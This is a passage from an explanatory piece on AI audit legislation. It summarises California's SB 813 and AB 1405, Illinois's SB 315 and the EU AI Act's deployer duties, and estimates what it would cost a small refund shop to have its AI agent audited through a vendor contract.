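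Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers and deployers a reason to volunteer for audits, but it could also encourage them to look for a lenient auditor.

The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not negotiate for a job with a client during its audit or accept work if a financial or business interest would impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and a violation can lead to removal from the register. Auditors in Gujarat also needed certification and could lose it, yet false reports were common, so registration alone may do little to prevent them.

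| Law | Whom it binds | Audit rule | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large model developers | Annual independent audit | From 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state agency and the auditors it recognises | Criteria for recognition; audits stay voluntary | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration and independence rules | From 1 January 2029 |

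None of these laws requires a deployer such as the refund shop to have its agent audited. The European Union's AI Act will put duties on deployers, mainly for uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them and keep their logs for at least six months. An ordinary refund agent would probably not be classed as high-risk.

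The shop would therefore have to get an audit through its contract with the vendor, and the contract could copy much of the Gujarat system. The shop and the vendor could share the cost, let a third party pick the auditor, and fix the fee in advance. At $6 a case, grading 500 cases costs about $3,000, so an offer to do it for $500 would be a warning sign. Having a second auditor regrade a random 100 of them would add about $600.
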